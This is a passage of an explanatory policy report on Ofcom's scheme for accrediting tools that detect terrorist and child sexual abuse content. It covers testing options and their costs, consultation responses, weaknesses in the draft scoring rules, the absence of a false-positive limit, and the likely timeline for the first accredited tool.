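| Outsourced | A third party, in its own facility | Ofcom needs less equipment and can expand the scheme easily | Few organisations are suitable, and Ofcom has to supervise them |
| Endpoint | The developer, on its own computers, with test data from a secure server | Cheap for Ofcom and close to real use | Developers handle the test data, which the law effectively rules out for abuse images |
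| Managed environment | Ofcom, in a facility it controls | Most control over the data and the test | Most complex and expensive to run |

PUBLIC thought the managed environment might suit abuse images best, and that looser arrangements might suit terrorist and harmless content. It found no single organisation that could run the whole scheme. Although the Act protects contractors who handle abuse images for Ofcom, PUBLIC expected few contractors to be suitable.

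The endpoint model would lose much of the benefit of independent testing. No outsider would watch the test, and a developer could keep the test items and train its next version on them. Ofcom would have to replace the data after each round to keep a withheld test set.

In a managed environment, the developer must package its tool to run on someone else's computers, which is difficult for some tools built for the cloud. PUBLIC warned that strict technical requirements could shut out smaller companies.

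### What would testing have cost?

| | Audit only | Audit and testing |
|---|---|---|
| First year | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £1.2 million to £9.3 million |
| Each later year | £146,000 to £628,000 | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

The largest cost would be a secure place to run the tests, at £1 million to £4.5 million. Test data would cost between £592,000 and £2.2 million, and each round of testing between £91,000 and £520,000. First-year costs would average about £21,000 to £222,000 per expected applicant with testing, and £4,500 to £43,000 without.

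PUBLIC estimates that testing would add £1.5 million to £5 million to the cost of the scheme from its launch to its fourth year. Its detailed figures show that this range applies only if the tests run in the cloud. Many of the people it consulted preferred to keep abuse images on dedicated premises, which the same figures imply would add £2.1 million to £8.8 million.

These estimates are rough because PUBLIC had no similar scheme to compare them with. Nobody can buy abuse images lawfully, so PUBLIC based the cost of test data on assumptions about lawful data. It acknowledged that the resulting figure may be too high, since public bodies and charities would probably charge Ofcom less.

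### Why did Ofcom advise against testing?

One reason Ofcom gave was the cost to itself and to developers. Applying is voluntary, and Ofcom also feared that the extra expense and complexity would discourage developers from doing so. If only a few tools were accredited, a platform that received a notice might have to pay an inflated price and find it hard to change supplier.

There is little evidence that testing would deter developers. PUBLIC held 11 interviews with likely applicants and industry associations while testing was still part of the plan. Of the companies, 63% said they would apply without conditions and another 26% said they would apply under certain conditions. Companies that agree to an interview may be unusually keen, so PUBLIC cut its estimates by a fifth. Some interviewees worried that a badly designed test would deter small developers. They asked for a chance to fix minor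 faults and for retests when the test setup caused a problem. Ofcom could have offered both.

PUBLIC had warned that leaving out independent testing could make the scheme look less rigorous. It suggested that Ofcom could recover part of the benefit by testing a tool's compatibility with a platform before issuing a notice. Ofcom has adopted this idea and will decide case by case whether such a test is appropriate. Testing at this stage helps because Ofcom knows which service will use the tool. However, a tool can gain accreditation without this test.

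### What did the police, companies and campaigners want?

The National Crime Agency, which leads British work against serious and organised crime, wanted test sets with a stated ratio of harmless to illegal content, and tests on real, synthetic, partly synthetic and "indeterminate" images. It thought testing every tool on the same real abuse images could build trust, but asked who would lawfully supply, check and store them. Videntifier, which makes image-matching software, suggested that Ofcom either require hash-matching companies to report results on named industry databases or give them a standard test database.

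Ofcom did not adopt either proposal. It replied that even if it required particular test data, there would be "no straightforward way to know" whether developers had manipulated the data or results to make their tools look more accurate. This is a good argument against letting developers run a common test unsupervised, but it applies just as strongly to tests on data that developers choose themselves, which the audit-based assessment allows. A common test set would at least let Ofcom compare the results of honest developers.

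Ofcom could have dealt with dishonesty by running the tests itself, as NIST did with face recognition programs. A cheaper option for harmless test data would be to require results signed by secure hardware.

Google wanted freedom to choose which measures to submit, and to reuse figures that companies already report under the EU's Digital Services Act. Ofcom agreed that those figures could count as evidence and did not insist on separate figures for British users. Google also warned that details of its detection methods could leak and help offenders, particularly if Ofcom handed the assessments to another organisation. It wanted any outside assessor to prove that it had no links to developers of detection tools. Ofcom accepted that independence and confidentiality would matter if it appointed one.

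The IWF hoped that accreditation would become a respected public mark like the BSI Kitemark, a British quality label. It also suggested a preliminary stage to help developers of new tools attract investment. Ofcom promised to consider what support to offer applicants but rejected the comparison with the Kitemark. Accreditation means only that Ofcom could consider requiring a tool in a notice, not that Ofcom endorses it.

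Several civil liberties groups, including Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group, wanted accreditation to include a human rights impact assessment. People who responded through an Open Rights Group campaign also asked Ofcom to consider the harm scanning itself could do, such as weakening end-to-end encryption. The social network X argued that accrediting tools for encrypted services was inappropriate because scanning individual items would compromise the encryption.

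Ofcom replied that a tool's effect on people's rights depends on the service and the content, which it will know only when it considers a notice. The Act requires it to weigh privacy and freedom of expression at that point. Ofcom declined to rule out any type of tool in advance. Leaving this assessment until then is reasonable, but it means Ofcom could accredit a tool before anyone has assessed how it would affect private messages.

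### How one grade can decide the result

The May draft from Ofcom sets out the scoring rules, which the Secretary of State was free to change before publishing the final version, the UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). Under the draft, an assessor grades the developer's answer to each question:

- 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive
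- 1 point if the evidence has notable limitations
- 0 points if the evidence is missing, or appears misleading or inaccurate

The questions belong to 16 objectives, which fall under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. The score for an objective or a principle is the percentage of available points that the developer earned:

score = 100 × (sum of grades) / (5 × number of questions)

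A tool needs at least 80 for the objective on performance metrics and at least 40 for each of the others. It also needs 60 for each principle and 60 overall. The overall score gives technical performance (T), fairness (F) and robustness (R) a weight of 30% each, and maintainability (M) a weight of 10%:

overall score = 0.3T + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.1M

The overall requirement has no effect, because a tool that scores at least 60 on every principle has a weighted average of at least 60, whatever the weights. It would have mattered under Ofcom's 2024 proposal, which required only 50 on each principle but 60 overall.

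Ofcom will set the questions separately from the standards. In this invented example of the technical performance principle, each objective has five questions.

| Objective | Grades | Score | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance metrics | 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 84 | 80 |
| Dataset quality | 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 52 | 40 |
| Reproducible performance | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 68 | 40 |
| Secondary validation | 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 52 | 40 |
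| Whole principle | | 64 | 60 |

The tool passes on this principle. But if the assessor found a notable limitation in one of the four strong answers on performance metrics, perhaps because the developer's test set contained few images of adolescents, that grade would drop from 5 to 1 and the score for performance metrics would fall from 84 to 68. The tool would then fail, although the principle as a whole would still score exactly 60. There is no grade between 5 and 1, so two competent assessors who disagree about one limitation could reach opposite results.

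The rules are much more lenient on the other objectives. If every answer earns either 5 or 1, at most a quarter of the answers on performance metrics can earn a 1, but up to three-quarters of those on dataset quality can, as long as the developer does well enough elsewhere to reach 60 for the principle. Yet good results on a poor dataset are weak evidence of how a tool will perform in use.

The grades also give developers a reason to exaggerate. A developer that admits its evidence is weak gets 1 point. If it exaggerates, it gets 5 points if the assessor believes it and none otherwise. Exaggerating therefore earns more points on average unless the assessor would catch it at least 80% of the time. A developer that misled a regulator would also risk its reputation, but the draft scoring rules contain no further penalty.

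### Is there a maximum false positive rate?

Ofcom's draft requires developers to measure and report their tool's false positive rate but sets no maximum. It sets no minimum true positive rate either, and does not mention that measure by name. It also calls for "other appropriate performance metrics" and results showing that the tool can detect the content in question.

Two tools with false positive rates of 1% and 0.01% could therefore both get full marks if their developers had documented their tests equally well. Among ten million harmless images, the first would wrongly flag 100,000 and the second 1,000. An assessor could mark down a tool whose results made it plainly unsuitable for its intended use, but would have no numerical threshold for deciding what counts as unsuitable.

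Ofcom defends this approach by saying that an acceptable error rate depends on the service, and that it will consider the false positive rate before it issues a notice. One person told PUBLIC that a tool with 97% accuracy might suit a small service with human moderators but could cause serious harm on a large platform. This is a good reason not to set a strict limit on false positives for all tools, but Ofcom could still set a generous limit that excludes tools with too many false positives for any service.

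### What if the developer never saw the data?

Some developers, like the Polish researchers, never see the images their tool learns from. The draft allows for this in three objectives: secondary validation (comparing the tool's decisions with expert human judgement), identifying bias, and data processing. The developer must provide whatever evidence it can. If it has none, it must satisfy Ofcom or the appointed assessor that it had no access, and explain what else it did to reassure itself. The assessor can then leave the question or the whole objective out of the score.

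Leaving out an objective can raise the score. In the example above, leaving out secondary validation would raise the technical performance score from 64 to 68. A developer with flawed evidence can therefore score lower than one with a valid reason for having no evidence.

The effect on fairness could be larger, because that principle has only three objectives. If the assessor leaves out bias and data processing, the fairness score depends entirely on whether Ofcom and the companies likely to use the tool can understand how it makes decisions. A developer could then pass the fairness principle without evidence on whether its tool misses more abuse of boys than of girls.

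Without these exceptions, the scheme might exclude developers merely for obeying the law on possessing abuse images. But Ofcom tells developers in this position to look for other ways to provide evidence, and a police force or hotline could test the tool for them. Ofcom could agree to leave out an objective only after the developer had at least asked for such a test.

### What does accreditation verify?

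In accreditation, the accreditor checks the developer's evidence for each of the five claims an outside auditor might want to test, but does not test any of the claims directly.

| Claim | What the assessor grades | What the assessor need not check |
|---|---|---|
| The reported error rates are true | The developer's results and its account of the tests | Whether the developer ran the tests as described |
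| The labels are right | Evidence of data processing and comparison with expert judgement, unless left out | The labelled items |
| The training data is what the developer says | Evidence about the quality and range of the data | The data itself |
| Retraining gives a similar model | Consistent performance in the settings the tool was designed for | A retrained version |
| The tested model is the one in use | Procedures for updates and monitoring | The version a platform runs |

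An audit can examine what a single test would miss, such as how the developer protects its systems, recovers from failures and watches for declining accuracy. It can also expose a careless developer, such as one that never compared its tool's decisions with those of experts. Ofcom's original plan would have kept these benefits because it added the tests after the audit.

The assessment applies to a particular product. Cyacomb, a British developer of detection tools, suggested that Ofcom might accredit hash matching in general, but Ofcom replied that this could defeat the purpose of checking each tool's accuracy. When Ofcom published its advice in May, it had not decided how software updates would affect accreditation. PUBLIC suggested linking accreditation to a specific version, so that a significantly changed tool would need a new assessment before Ofcom could require its use.

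Outsiders may learn little from the results. Ofcom must publish a list of accredited tools each year, but according to PUBLIC it does not have to publish their scores or name the developers that failed. A platform's users could learn that a tool had passed but not its false positive rate. PUBLIC also warned that developers might present accreditation as a guarantee, leading companies to adopt tools that perform badly.

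### Has any tool been accredited?

Ofcom could not accredit a tool until the government published the standards on 4 September 2026. In May it had not yet decided whether to run the assessments itself or appoint another organisation.

PUBLIC estimated that setting up the scheme would take 6 to 14 months and that each accreditation might then take another 4 to 9. If the work began when the standards came out, the first accredited tool would appear between July 2027 and August 2028. Even if Ofcom started preparing in May 2026, the earliest date would be March 2027, so it is very unlikely that any tool had been accredited by early December 2026. Ofcom wrote its annual report for 2025 before giving its advice, so the report for 2026 will be the first that could list an accredited tool.
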